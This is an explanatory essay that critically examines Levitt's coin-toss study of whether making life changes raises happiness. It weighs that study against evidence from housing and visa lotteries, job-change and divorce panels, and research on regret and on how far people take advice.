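The six-month estimate for important decisions uses answers about only 36% of the tosses, partly because Levitt stopped the surveys early. The missing answers could bias the estimate if failing to reply was related to both the coin's result and people's happiness. Researchers normally can't check this because they know nothing about the people who didn't reply. But some of those people's friends did reply, and told Levitt what the participants had done and how happy they seemed. He then compared response rates among participants whose friends had answered. These are the rates at six months for important decisions.

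| What the friend reported | Participants who answered |
| --- | --- |
| Followed the coin | 75% |
| Did not follow the coin | 68% |
| Happier than average, made a change | 82% |
| Happier than average, made no change | 69% |
| Less happy than average, made a change | 69% |
| Less happy than average, made no change | 64% |

People who followed the coin were somewhat more likely to answer the follow-up surveys, so Levitt's data overstate how often people followed it. He calculates that this might account for 25–30% of the apparent effect on behaviour at six months, in which case the coin changed what about 8% of people did, rather than 11%.

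This doesn't necessarily mean the happiness estimate is too high. Levitt explains that the estimate could become a mixture of the true effect and the simple difference in happiness between people who changed and people who did not. That difference was 1.0 points, so the true effect would have to be about 2.6 to produce the 2.15 he found. But he adds that people who are especially eager to please a researcher might differ from other participants, in which case the bias could go either way.

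Happy people who had made a change were also especially likely to reply, perhaps because they were proud of how it had turned out. Levitt estimates that this exaggerates the simple comparison by about 20% at six months. He argues that it should barely affect the coin-based estimate, since both the heads and tails groups include such people. That slightly understates the bias, because the heads group contains more people who changed. The coin-based estimate would be too high by roughly 0.2 points, about the same as the simple comparison.

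Levitt found no sign of a much more damaging pattern, in which happy people replied more often after heads and unhappy people more often after tails. Among participants whose friends rated them happier than average, 77% replied after heads and 75% after tails. Among the less happy, 66% replied after heads and 63% after tails.

This is reassuring, but the check covers only 478 participants and has a wide margin of error. It can't rule out, for example, that heads raised the response rate by 10 percentage points more among happy people than among unhappy ones. If the happy group scored three points higher on average, this difference would add about 0.8 to the estimated effect on compliers. Levitt reports in a footnote that he did find this bias at six months for the less important decisions.

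### Whether they answered honestly

Participants knew that Levitt wanted them to follow the coin, so some may have falsely said they did. Their friends' accounts suggest that false reports were rare, and any would make the happiness estimate too small.

A worse problem would be if people exaggerated how happy they were after making a change, to convince themselves that it had been right. Levitt tested this by replacing participants' ratings of their own happiness with their friends' ratings of it. At six months, people who had made an important change were 1.34 points happier than those who had not by their own ratings, and 1.41 points happier by their friends'. At two months, both gaps were 1.01 points.

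The close match makes gross exaggeration unlikely, although a person who puts on a brave face for a survey may do the same for friends. The test also covers only the simple comparison between people who changed and people who didn't. Levitt redid the coin-based estimate with the friends' ratings, but at the later survey its standard error was nearly three points, which he says is too large to reject any reasonable hypothesis. Friends' reports support the raw data behind the two-point gain, but nobody has independently confirmed the gain itself.

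Levitt also says that people who followed the coin may have exaggerated their happiness, whichever way it landed. The main text of his article gives no result for this. It probably matters less than it seems to, because both people who changed after heads and people who stayed after tails would exaggerate. Across all decisions, about 60% of each group had followed the coin by six months, so most of the exaggeration would cancel out.

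Participants may also have guessed what Levitt hoped to find, since many knew the Freakonomics argument for quitting. Levitt disguised the study's purpose and told participants in both surveys that he cared only about the truth. Still, a fan who had quit after getting heads might have felt some pressure to report that it had turned out well.

### The people who tossed the coins

Levitt accepts that a coin would have much less influence on the general public than on the young, highly educated people who came to his website. He sees less reason to think that the effect of changing would differ, but he considers whether the site attracted people who are bad at making decisions and put off obvious changes for far too long. Such people might gain unusually much when they finally acted. He replies that they should then have been happier within two months, but they were no happier by that point.

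This reply is weak because the two-month estimate for important decisions has an interval from about −0.4 to 1.5, which is compatible with a substantial early gain. Also, even someone who should have left a marriage years ago may be miserable for the first two months alone.

In Levitt's working paper, the estimated gain from an important change was similar for people who had been less happy than average before the toss (2.2 points) and people who had been happier (2.0), so the people who gained were not especially unhappy beforehand. An article published by the World Economic Forum (2016) nonetheless draws a narrower lesson than Levitt does, that people so unhappy with a job or relationship that they would leave on the advice of a coin should probably leave. The people who gained shared a willingness to let a coin change what they did about an important decision, and it's unclear how many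 other people are like that.

The best way to find out would be to repeat the experiment with a different audience. Searches for work published up to December 2026 found no replication, reanalysis or detailed critique. If the true gain were half of Levitt's estimate and the coin again changed the behaviour of 11% of people, researchers would need about 8,000 six-month answers on important decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. They would also need people who hadn't heard of the first result, because those who had might expect to be happier after a change.

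### Were they too cautious?

Even if important changes did make these people happier, they hadn't necessarily been making a mistake. Levitt's argument that torn people should do equally well either way comes from expected utility theory, in which people choose the option with the best average result, weighting each possible result by its probability. The argument assumes that people who can't choose value the two options about equally, and that their expectations are right on average.

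Levitt attributes the compliers' gain to status quo bias, an excessive tendency to leave things as they are. He also found that, two months after the toss, fewer people had made a change than their own predictions implied. The shortfall had disappeared by six months, so people seem to have delayed changing rather than refused to, though their predictions covered only the first two months.

One problem is that not all the compliers were undecided. In Levitt's working paper, people who had been uncertain whether they would make an important change gained 1.8 points from it, with a standard error of 1.1. People who had thought a change likely or unlikely gained 2.7, with a standard error of 0.8. The argument about indifference applies most naturally to the uncertain group, whose gain is not clearly different from zero. The difference between the two estimates could be chance. But some people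 in the second group may have already decided to leave and not got around to it, and a push would help them even if they had judged their situation well.

People may also care about things other than their own happiness. A woman might expect to be two points happier if she left a well-paid job, but also want to keep paying her brother's college fees. She could be exactly torn. If many people like her tossed coins, those who quit because they got heads would end up happier, even though none of them had misjudged anything. Levitt acknowledges that self-reported happiness is only a stand-in for what economists mean by utility, but his argument works only if the two are close.

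Participants' decisions may also have harmed other people, which Levitt didn't measure. When someone ends a relationship, their partner may be much less happy for a long time, and children may be affected too. A participant who hesitated for their sake was perhaps being considerate rather than overcautious. The total effect on everyone involved could be negative even if the participant gained 2.7 points.

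Six months is also a short time to judge a career change or the end of a marriage. Results at that point could overstate the benefit for someone who quits a job and enjoys the freedom until their savings run out, or understate it for someone whose new business takes years to succeed. Levitt points out that the gains had not faded by six months, contrary to the theory that people soon return to their usual level of happiness. He doubts that he could get reliable answers from the same participants later, because the experiment's purpose and results are now public.

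Careful people also have good reason to favour staying when a change is hard to undo. A man who stays with his partner in January can still leave in May, but if he leaves in January he may be unable to go back. Staying gives him time to learn more, so he should leave only if leaving looks clearly better. So when he is torn, he already expects that leaving would make him happier in the coming months. We would therefore expect a gain at six months for someone who had weighed this correctly, although it's hard to say whether it could be as large as two points.

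Researchers could test for excessive caution more directly by asking people before the toss how happy they expected to be if they changed and if they stayed, then comparing these forecasts with the results. If people who changed turned out much happier than they had predicted, and people who stayed did not, that would be good evidence that people had undervalued the change. Levitt's article doesn't report any such forecasts.

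### Choosing change when undecided

Levitt's public advice went further than his article. In the article he calls the results "merely suggestive". But in a press release from Oxford University Press, *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), he says "we would all be better off if we did more quitting" and recommends choosing change whenever you cannot decide.

The rule's "whenever" is too broad because it includes less important decisions, such as diets and tattoos, where changing made no clear difference to happiness. Most of the gain on important decisions came from quitting jobs and ending relationships, so there is little reason to apply the rule to moving house or going back to school.

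Levitt's rule would also apply to people like the nine in ten participants whose important decisions the coin didn't change. Some of those who got heads but didn't make the change may have had good reasons, such as a sick child or a large debt. Someone who applied the rule strictly would have to ignore such reasons, and the experiment provides no estimate of how a change would have affected these participants.

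Levitt's results are more defensible as a tie-breaker. Someone who has thought for months about leaving a job or a partner, can afford to leave, and has no children to consider can reasonably treat them as a modest reason to go. The results should carry no weight for someone torn over whether to have a child, because the estimate for that decision is slightly negative and very uncertain, and the choice is permanent.

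## Do other major life changes leave people happier?

Levitt's estimate that undecided people gained about two points of happiness from an important change rests on one experiment with a six-month follow-up. Other researchers have studied larger changes for longer. Their best evidence comes from lotteries that governments used to ration housing help and visas, because winners and losers had applied for the same change and were separated only by chance. Surveys that follow people through new jobs and break-ups cover decisions more like the ones Levitt studied, but they are weaker evidence that the change itself affected happiness.

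### Vouchers to leave a poor neighbourhood

Between 1994 and 1998, a US Department of Housing and Urban Development experiment called Moving to Opportunity enrolled 4,604 families living in public housing in very poor parts of Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York. In over 40% of the households, someone had been the victim of a crime in the previous six months, and about three-quarters of applicants said getting away from gangs and drugs was one of their two main reasons for wanting to move. Some families won a voucher that paid part of the rent on a private home. Some of these vouchers could be used anywhere, and others only in areas where fewer than 10% of residents were poor. The remaining families formed a control group that got no help from the programme.

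*Neighborhood Effects on the Long-Term Well-Being of Low-Income Adults* (Ludwig and colleagues, 2012) reports interviews with 3,273 of the adults 10 to 15 years later. The response rate was about 90% and similar in every group, so missing answers are much less of a worry than in Levitt's experiment. The interviewers did not know who had won.

Winning a voucher had no detectable effect on the adults' economic self-sufficiency, but it raised their happiness by 0.098 standard deviations (95% interval 0.02 to 0.17). Their physical and mental health also seemed slightly better, though neither difference was clearly distinguishable from zero.

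These are effects of being offered a voucher, and only a little over half of the winners used one. If the vouchers helped only the families who used them, each gained about 0.18 standard deviations. Levitt's estimate is surprisingly large by comparison. Getting heads on an important decision raised average happiness by about 0.11 standard deviations, nearly the same as being offered a voucher. But the coin persuaded only 11% of people, so the estimated gain for each of them is two points, or about one standard deviation. That is more than five times the gain of an adult who used a voucher to leave public housing. The two experiments used different happiness questions at very different times, and some of the families' gain may have faded. Still, the comparison is a reason to suspect that the true effect of Levitt's changes is toward the lower end of his interval, which starts at 0.9 points.

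The vouchers helped most where they changed families' neighbourhoods the most. Ludwig and colleagues estimate that living in an area with a poverty rate 13 percentage points lower raises happiness by as much as the gap in happiness between families whose incomes differ by $13,000, which is a large difference for people whose average income was about $20,000. However, only the neighbourhood estimate comes from the lottery. The income estimate comes from comparing richer families with poorer ones, who differ in many other ways. Families with vouchers also reported fewer housing problems and felt safer, so better housing and safety, rather than less poor neighbours, may explain why they were happier than the control group.

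One goal of the law that authorized the experiment was to raise adults' earnings, and the vouchers failed to do that. But only about 6% of applicants had named getting a job among their main reasons for moving, so happiness was probably closer to what they wanted. Nearly all the adults were women, many with children. In *Long-Term Neighborhood Effects on Low-Income Families*, Ludwig, Duncan and colleagues (2013) found that girls did better on some measures while boys did worse.

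### A visa lottery in Tonga

In 2002 New Zealand began offering permanent residence to an extra 250 Tongans a year, chosen by lottery. About one in ten applicants won. For *Miserable Migrants?* (2012), Stillman, Gibson and colleagues surveyed winners and losers twice. The first survey reached 101 households that had moved, on average 11 months after they arrived. The second took place almost three years later. About 15% of the winners had not moved by the first survey, partly because they needed a job offer in New Zealand, so the researchers used the lottery as an instrumental variable, much as Levitt used the coin.

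By the second survey, moving had roughly quadrupled household income. Its effects on how people felt were much less uniform:

| Measure at about four years | Average among lottery losers | Effect of moving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How often happy in the past month (1 to 5) | 4.3 | −0.8 |
| Four other mental health questions (4 to 20) | 12.5 | +3.0 |
| Place on a ladder from poorest to richest (1 to 10) | 6.1 | no clear change |
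| Place on a ladder of respect (1 to 10) | 6.8 | −0.8 |
| Whether income meets everyday needs (1 to 4) | 2.2 | +0.2 |

Answers to the first question alone suggest that migration made people less happy. But their combined score on the next four questions, about feeling calm, cheerful, downhearted and nervous, improved by a large amount. It is strange for happiness to fall while a score that includes cheerfulness rises. Because the published results combine the four answers, cheerfulness may have fallen while the other three improved.

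The loss of respect is easier to understand. Many of the migrants had been nurses, teachers or public servants in Tonga, where they earned more than most people. In New Zealand they started as farmhands, janitors and labourers, earning about three-quarters of the median wage. If they now compared themselves with New Zealanders, they could be several times richer than before and still feel that they ranked no higher.

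These results come from a small sample. The researchers re-interviewed only 75 of the 124 households that lost the draw, and the winners they surveyed were more likely than the losers to have had a job beforehand. Adjusting for such differences barely changed the estimates. The migrants showed little sign of wanting to undo the decision, since only one had returned to Tonga by the second survey. They may have valued the income, or their children's prospects, more than feeling happy every day.

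### German pupils on the borderline

Some decisions matter less than they seem to at the time. German schools sort children into three tracks at about age ten. The highest track leads to university and the other two lead to apprenticeships. Dustmann, Puhani and Schönberg (2017), in *The Long-Term Effects of Early Track Choice*, studied what happened to pupils born between 1961 and 1976 who were on the borderline between two tracks.

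Children born in July usually started school a year later than children born in June. They were therefore older when teachers and parents chose a track, tended to do better in class, and were more likely to enter a higher track. Being born in July rather than June moved at least 4% of pupils up a track. It probably mattered only for borderline pupils, since very strong and very weak pupils would have gone to the same track anyway.

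The researchers then looked up men's wages from age 30 in social security records. July-born men had entered work later and so had less experience at any given age. After adjusting for this, the researchers found that wages differed by at most about 0.1% between men born in June and July. Dividing this difference by the share of pupils who changed track gives an estimated effect of a higher track on wages of between −2.5% and 0.9%, depending on the method. The intervals around these estimates exclude any gain above 7%. Simple comparisons of people who completed different tracks show wage gaps of 16% between the low and middle tracks and 23% between the middle and high tracks. Birth month also had no visible effect on unemployment or on whether men did white-collar work.

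Being older in class might affect wages in other ways, which would break the assumption behind the division. But earlier studies found that any such lasting effect was positive, so it would have made the higher track look better than it was.

Dustmann and colleagues attribute the result to second chances. Pupils could move up at 15 or 16, and pupils on the high track could later choose not to go to university, so many who started on the wrong track eventually corrected it. The researchers did not measure happiness, and a child may have had a hard few years in the wrong school. But when a choice is borderline and people can later reverse it, choosing wrongly may do almost no long-run harm.

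### Changing jobs

The best long-running evidence on quitting a job, the decision Levitt's participants faced most often, comes from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which interviews the same people every year. *How Job Changes Affect People's Lives* (Chadi and Hetschko, 2021) used it to follow 22,564 workers, who together made 4,048 job changes after resigning. The workers rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10.

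Life satisfaction dipped in the last interview before people resigned. In the first interview in the new job, it was 0.32 points higher than just before the change and 0.20 points higher than a year before that. It fell back over the following year, but two years into the new job people were still more satisfied than just before they left the old one. The same data show a similar gain for getting married or having a child. Job satisfaction follows the same pattern, but more sharply. Chadi and Hetschko (2018), in *The magic of the new*, found that people who chose to move were exceptionally satisfied with their new job, but only briefly.

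A gain of 0.32 points is about a sixteenth of Levitt's estimate for quitting. The two figures come from different groups, since most people who resign haven't spent months undecided. But it is hard to believe that people who quit because of a coin toss gained so much more than people who left for a job they had chosen.

The panel estimate is also more likely to be too high than too low. Chadi and Hetschko generally left out people who were unemployed at their next interview, so the estimate misses most of those who quit and found no new job. Satisfaction dipped before people resigned, so some of the later rise would probably have happened anyway. People who change jobs may also have been better off to begin with. Using the same panel, Kaiser, Hennecke and Luhmann (2020), in *The interplay of domain- and life satisfaction in predicting life events*, found that among workers equally satisfied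 with their jobs, those happier with life as a whole were more likely to change jobs later. They suspect that such people have more resources that help them act. Comparing each worker with their own past removes lasting differences of this kind, but not temporary ones, such as a recovery from illness that makes someone both happier and readier to change jobs.

To get round this, Chadi and Hetschko looked at 593 job changes forced by workplace closures. Life satisfaction did not rise (−0.05 points, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.09), and satisfaction with family life fell. So a new employer does not make people happier merely by being new. Quitting could still help, because someone who resigns can wait for a good offer, while someone whose workplace shuts often has to take what is available. There was weak evidence that people willing to take risks did better after a forced move than cautious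 people. Chadi and Hetschko also cite American research in which many workers earned more after being forced to switch, which fits Levitt's view that some people stay too long.

### Separation and divorce

Levitt estimated that people who broke up because of the coin gained 2.7 points, but panel studies of break-ups usually find a loss. *Dissolution of Non-cohabiting Relationships and Changes in Life Satisfaction and Mental Health* (2022) followed people whose relationship ended with a partner they did not live with. Men's life satisfaction fell by 0.40 points at first and was still below its earlier level years later. Women's fell by 0.18 and had recovered by the following year. For comparison, being unemployed lowered life satisfaction by about 0.6 points in the same data.

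These averages mix people who left with people whose partner left them. Levitt's participants were all considering leaving, so a break-up could make them happier even if it makes the average person less happy. Outside events can also cause both the break-up and the unhappiness, as when a man loses his job, becomes depressed and then his girlfriend leaves him.

The effect of divorce is also hard to measure because people are often unhappy long before it happens. *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (Clark, Diener and colleagues, 2008) used 20 waves of the German panel and found that several life events affected satisfaction before they occurred as well as afterwards. Suppose a woman's life satisfaction is 7.2 in a good year of her marriage, 6.4 in the year before she divorces and 6.9 three years after the divorce. She has gained 0.5 points since the year before the divorce but lost 0.3 since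 the good year. The effect of divorcing, however, is the difference between 6.9 and what her satisfaction would have been by then if she had stayed. In a failing marriage that might have been 6.0, which would make the effect a gain of 0.9.

### Which changes fade

Psychologists use the term "adaptation" for a return to an earlier level of happiness. According to the strongest version of the theory, described in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* (Luhmann and Intelisano, 2018), everyone inevitably returns to their own baseline, or set point, so no decision could make anyone happier for long.

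In long panel studies, people adapt fully to some life events but not others. Clark and colleagues could not rule out complete adaptation to marriage, divorce, the death of a spouse, the birth of a child or being laid off, but men who remained unemployed showed little sign of getting used to it. Richard Lucas reviewed German and British panels and found that the lift from marriage disappears within a couple of years, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Study Reports on the State of Human Happiness*. *Were COVID and the Great Recession well-being reducing?* (2024) summarizes work in which people had not fully adapted to unemployment or severe disability even after many years.

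Going through an event again can be harder or easier than the first time. Luhmann and Eid (2009), in *Does it Really Feel the Same?*, found that life satisfaction dropped further with each spell of unemployment but was higher at a second divorce than at the first. People who divorce twice are unusual, though, and may have found leaving a marriage easier from the start.

The broadest summary, *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events* (Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2012), is a meta-analysis of studies that tracked people after events such as marriage, divorce, unemployment, retirement and moving. Most events affected how people evaluated their lives more strongly and consistently than they affected mood. Events that most people consider desirable did not reliably have better effects than events they consider undesirable. So it is risky to judge advice by whether it led to something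 that sounds good, such as a wedding.

Survey timing affects these results. A yearly interview may take place a week or 11 months after an event, and averaging the two obscures how happiness changes over time. *Zooming in on Life Events* (2012) dated events to within three months instead of 12 and got a clearer view of adaptation, especially to bad events. The choice of comparison group also matters. *Do stressful life events impact long-term well-being?* (2022) compared people who had been through stressful events with similar people who had not, and found that life satisfaction, self-esteem and three other measures stayed fairly stable over the following year.

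Adaptation doesn't prove that a decision didn't matter. A divorced woman who returns to her old level of happiness may still be much happier than she would have been in the marriage. The housing experiment, which did have a comparison group, found a difference in happiness more than ten years after the lottery. That is hard to reconcile with a fixed set point, unless the benefit kept coming from something people never get used to, such as not being afraid to go outside.

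### Regret and memory

People's judgments of their own decisions change over time in a different way from their happiness. In *The Temporal Pattern to the Experience of Regret* (1994), Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec asked people about two students who were thinking of changing universities. One moved, the other stayed, and both were unhappy with the result. Most respondents (76%) thought the one who moved would feel more regret at first, but 63% thought the one who stayed would feel more in the long run. In a telephone survey, 75% of adults looking back on their lives said they regretted things they had not done more than things they had.

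Gilovich and Medvec proposed several reasons. People can often repair a bad action, for instance by going back to their old university, or find something good in it. Their reasons for not acting, such as fear, come to seem weaker with time. The consequences of a bad action are also known, while someone who never acted can keep imagining how well acting might have gone.

The pattern has held up moderately well. Siu Kit Yeung and Gilad Feldman repeated four of the original studies with 988 Americans in 2022 and found it in three, though more weakly, but not in the fourth. Levitt's results do not fit the short-run half of the pattern, because two months after the toss, people who had made a change because of the coin were more likely to think they had decided correctly. Even lasting regret about not acting is poor evidence that acting would have been better, since the person is comparing their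 real life with an imagined one.

People also come to favour what they chose. In 1956 Jack Brehm asked women to rate household appliances, let them choose one of two to keep, and had them rate everything again. They rated the chosen appliance higher than before and the rejected one lower. But in 2010 M. Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that the same result could appear even if nobody's preferences changed.

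Ratings are imprecise, so a woman who rates two appliances equally and then picks the toaster probably already liked it slightly more, and her second rating is likely to reflect that. Later experiments corrected for this, and a 2021 meta-analysis of 43 of them by Maya Enisman and colleagues still found that choosing had a moderate effect on preference. Most of the choices in these experiments were trivial, and people may have a stronger motive to justify leaving a country or a marriage.

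Asking people whether a decision improved their lives can give the wrong answer even when they are sincere. Stillman and colleagues asked the Tongan migrants where they had stood on the two ladders before they left. Men placed themselves about three-quarters of a step higher in wealth and two-thirds of a step higher in respect than they remembered being before the move. But compared with the people who lost the lottery, the migrants had not clearly risen in wealth and had fallen in respect. The researchers suggest that the migrants judged their old lives by New Zealand standards and so rated them lower. A wish to believe that the move had been worthwhile would produce the same answers, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

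### What a six-month survey would have missed

Six months after the visa draw, most winners would still have been in Tonga, looking for a job offer or waiting for their papers. Even a survey 11 months after they arrived was too early to show most of the fall in happiness, which was 0.1 points then and about 0.8 points three years later. The improvement in the other mental health questions grew over the same period, from 1.8 points to 3.0.

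In the housing experiment, the two groups' surroundings differed most early on. After one year, the average control family lived in an area where 50% of people were poor, compared with 34% for families offered a voucher. By the final survey, the gap had shrunk to about three points, mainly because control families had moved to less poor areas on their own. Nobody asked about happiness until that survey, so it is unknown whether the gain in happiness had grown or faded by then.

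Six months into secondary school in Germany, borderline pupils on different tracks had different lessons and very different classmates. Switching between tracks at 16 and 19 later made their careers similar, which a researcher who followed them for only those six months would have missed.

Levitt's six-month figures could overstate the lasting benefit of quitting a job and understate the lasting benefit of leaving a partner. In the panel, satisfaction peaks at the first interview after a resignation, which takes place about six months into the new job on average if job changes are spread evenly through the year. Six months after a break-up, women have not yet recovered. Six months is also too soon to measure regret that develops later among people who stayed.

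## How much do people change their minds when they are advised?

Levitt's coin toss changed the choice that about 11% of people made on an important decision, even though it carried no information about their lives. A knowledgeable adviser should have more influence. Psychologists have mostly measured how much advice influences people in the laboratory, using factual questions such as how many calories a meal contains. People in these experiments typically move their answers between a third and two-fifths of the way toward the advice, and they would usually be more accurate if they moved further.

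### Measuring how far people move

In 1995 Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley introduced the judge-advisor system, which is now the standard experiment on advice. A person called the judge makes an estimate, sees an advisor's estimate, and then gives a final estimate, which may be unchanged.

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked students in Jerusalem for the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal (1869). After answering them all, the students saw each question again, next to their own answer and one from another student. Someone who had guessed 1905 for the canal might learn that "advisor K" had said 1830. The students then gave a final answer. Yaniv paid a bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average, so the students had a reason to use the advice well.

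Researchers summarize the result as the weight of advice, the share of the distance to the advice that a person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone first guesses 100, the advice is 200, and their final answer is 137, the weight is (137 − 100) / (200 − 100) = 0.37. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 0.5 means they moved halfway towards it, and 1 means they adopted it fully. A few people move away from the advice, which gives a negative weight. Researchers usually record this as 0, which makes the average slightly too high.

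A high weight doesn't mean the advice did any good. In Yaniv's third experiment, a computer made up the advice by shifting the student's own guess up or down by 15 to 75 years, so half of it pointed away from the truth. The students still moved about 30% of the way toward it, and their average error fell only from 65.6 years to 63.4.

### The average shift

Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. The average weight was 0.39. It depended on how the experimenters had described the adviser:

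| Description of the adviser | Average shift toward the advice |
| --- | --- |
| Suggests low quality, such as a novice | 32% |
| Neutral, such as another participant | 37% |
| Suggests high quality, such as an expert | 48% |

People gave two-thirds as much weight to advisers described as poor as to those described as good, a surprisingly small difference. The participants' average age, the share who were women and their country's level of individualism had no detectable effect.

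If two people are equally accurate, each should usually give the other's estimate a weight of 0.5. On average, people give it less. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting, meaning that people give their own opinion more weight than its relative accuracy justifies. The discounting may be somewhat larger than these averages suggest, since Bailey and colleagues found signs that studies with low weights were missing from the published record. Earlier reviews usually found that people moved an average of 20–30% of the way toward the advice.

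The pool includes at least five articles by Francesca Gino, a behavioural scientist. Problems with the data led journals to retract four other papers co-authored by Gino, in 2021 and 2023. Gino has denied falsifying data. The general finding doesn't depend on the advice articles by Gino, because they are a small part of the 53 in the pool and researchers unconnected with Gino have found egocentric discounting many times.

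### Ignoring, adopting and compromising

Many people move much more or much less than the average of 0.37, which is about a third of the way toward the advice. In Yaniv's first experiment, the weight placed on the advice was about 0.3 or less in 58% of the answers, about 0.7 or more in 22%, and in between in the other 20%.

Soll and Larrick (2009) argued that people mostly either choose their own estimate or the adviser's, or average the two. Across Bednarik and Schultze's four experiments, summarized in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (2015), people chose one estimate outright in nearly half of cases and averaged the two in about 20%. In the rest, they compromised but favoured one estimate.

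Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, describe a statistical model of this behaviour, called the dual-hurdle model. It treats advice-taking as two steps. A person first declines the advice, adopts it or decides to compromise. Only someone who compromises then has to work out how far to move. The average weight is therefore:

average weight = share who adopt + (share who compromise × their average weight)

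Suppose that 40 people in 100 ignore the advice, 10 adopt it fully and 50 compromise, moving 54% of the way towards it on average. The average shift across all 100 people is 0.10 + (0.50 × 0.54) = 0.37, or 37% of the way. Those who compromise give the advice slightly more weight than their own opinion, so the average is low only because 40 people ignore the advice.

Real data are less tidy than this example. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, presented at a 2026 conference, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues fitted the model to over 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but the pattern varied greatly, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised. Himmelstein and Budescu also reanalysed an experiment on the distances between European capitals and found that people who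 compromised gave more weight to their own estimates than to the advice, so discounting did not come only from people who refused the advice outright.

The weight of advice also doesn't determine what share of people would follow advice on a yes-or-no decision. Suppose an adviser is 90% sure that a woman should quit her job. If she starts out 30% sure and moves 37% of the way toward the adviser's view, she ends up 52% sure and may well quit. If she starts out 10% sure, moving the same share of the way leaves her only 40% sure, and she probably stays. So if everyone in a group has a weight of 0.37, nearly all of them or almost none of them could follow the advice, depending on how sure they were at the start.

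### What discounting costs

Suppose two people each estimate the number of coins in a jar. Neither tends to guess too high or too low, and each has a typical error (standard deviation) of 20 coins, which is a variance of 400. If their errors are independent, one person's overestimate will often partly cancel the other's underestimate. The variance of their average is (400 + 400) / 4 = 200, so its typical error is about 14 coins. For any other weight w on the advice, the variance is:

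(1 − w)² × 400 + w² × 400

This gives the following typical errors for different ways of using the advice.

| What people do | Average weight | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone ignores the advice | 0 | 20.0 |
| Everyone moves halfway | 0.50 | 14.1 |
| Everyone moves 37% of the way | 0.37 | 14.6 |
| 40% ignore it, 10% adopt it, 50% move 54% of the way | 0.37 | 17.3 |
| 63% ignore it, 37% adopt it | 0.37 | 20.0 |

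Moving 37% of the way toward an adviser's estimate is almost as good as moving halfway. People lose the benefit when they choose one estimate outright, because the errors in the two estimates can no longer cancel. A group whose members all move 37% of the way therefore gets most of the benefit of advice, while a group in which 37% of members adopt the advice outright and the rest ignore it gets none, even though both give the advice the same average weight.

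Choosing one estimate instead of averaging makes sense when one person is much more accurate and the judge can tell who. Bednarik and Schultze show that the best weight on advice is the judge's error variance divided by the sum of the judge's and adviser's error variances. If the judge's error variance is 300 and the adviser's is 100, the best weight is 0.75. They calculate that choosing the better estimate beats simple averaging only when the other estimate has more than three times its variance. These results assume that the errors are independent and centred on the truth. If both people got their information from the same misleading article, averaging won't correct the error they share.

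In Yaniv's first experiment, advice cut the students' average error from 56.2 years to 44.8, even though they gave it an average weight of only 0.27. He calculated that the best weight would have averaged 0.44. Raising every student's weight by the difference would have reduced the remaining error by only about 3% for the better-informed half and 5% for the others, and the improvement was not statistically significant. He concludes that most of the benefit comes from considering a second opinion at all. His calculation may understate the benefit of better weighting, because it also raises the weights of students who had already fully adopted the advice, which moves their estimates beyond it.

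People lose more accuracy by discounting advice when the adviser is better than they are. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 89 people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, with help from seven artificial advisers. In the first experiment, the advisers were on average as accurate as the participants, who gave their advice a weight of 0.36. Advice still raised the share of accurate answers from 42% to 51%.

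The researchers designed one adviser to be right 20 percentage points more often than the participant. With its help, people improved by 16 points but still finished 6 points below the adviser, so they would have done better to copy it. They were 12 points below what the best possible combination of the two opinions would have achieved. With an adviser designed to be as accurate as the participant, people fell only 4 points short of the best possible combination.

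### Why people favour their own estimates

Yaniv's explanation is that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. A student who remembers a lesson about nineteenth-century shipping has some grounds for answering 1905, but gets no explanation for the adviser's answer of 1830. In his first experiment, students who knew more gave advice less weight (0.20, compared with 0.33 for those who knew less), which fits his explanation if they could recall more evidence for their answers. This is weak support, because people who know more ought to rely more on themselves whatever the cause of discounting.

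Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, tested whether people favour an estimate because they know the reasons for it. They asked 99 people to estimate life expectancy in eight countries, then showed them their answers alongside other people's. For one country, they secretly labelled a made-up number as the participant's own and the participant's real answer as someone else's. If the explanation were right, participants should have preferred the answer labelled as someone else's.

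Of the 99, 76 didn't notice the swap. They gave their own answer a weight of only 0.39 when they thought it was someone else's, so they favoured a number they wrongly believed was theirs. They still gave it more weight than genuine advice on the other questions (0.23), and Trouche and colleagues suspect that this was because they had seen the number before. When the researchers repeated the experiment using only numbers that participants had entered earlier, the weight fell to 0.26. The experiments are good evidence that access to reasons can't fully explain why people discount advice, although people may have had few reasons for a guess about life expectancy in Brazil to begin with.

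People might also invent reasons afterwards for whatever they think they said. Trouche and colleagues tested for this by telling another group to answer as fast as possible, and discounting was just as strong. But these participants took 5.4 seconds on average, compared with 6.3 without the instruction, so they may still have had time to think of a reason.

People may also discount advice because they overrate themselves. Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, compared this explanation with access to reasons. According to Trouche and colleagues, judges in that study did overrate their ability relative to their advisers', but this did not fully account for the discounting. Similarly, Zonca and colleagues' participants estimated that they and their advisers had been about equally accurate (55% and 56%), yet still favoured themselves.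 In the second experiment, the researchers told people how accurate both sides were, and the average weight on advice was 0.35, almost the same as before.

A third possible explanation is anchoring, in which people start from their own first estimate and don't move far enough from it. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, a 2018 paper, gives two reasons to doubt this. People still discount advice when they receive it before they see the question, and so have no first estimate to start from. And if anchoring were the cause, people would make many small adjustments, but they often don't adjust at all and sometimes adopt the advice completely.

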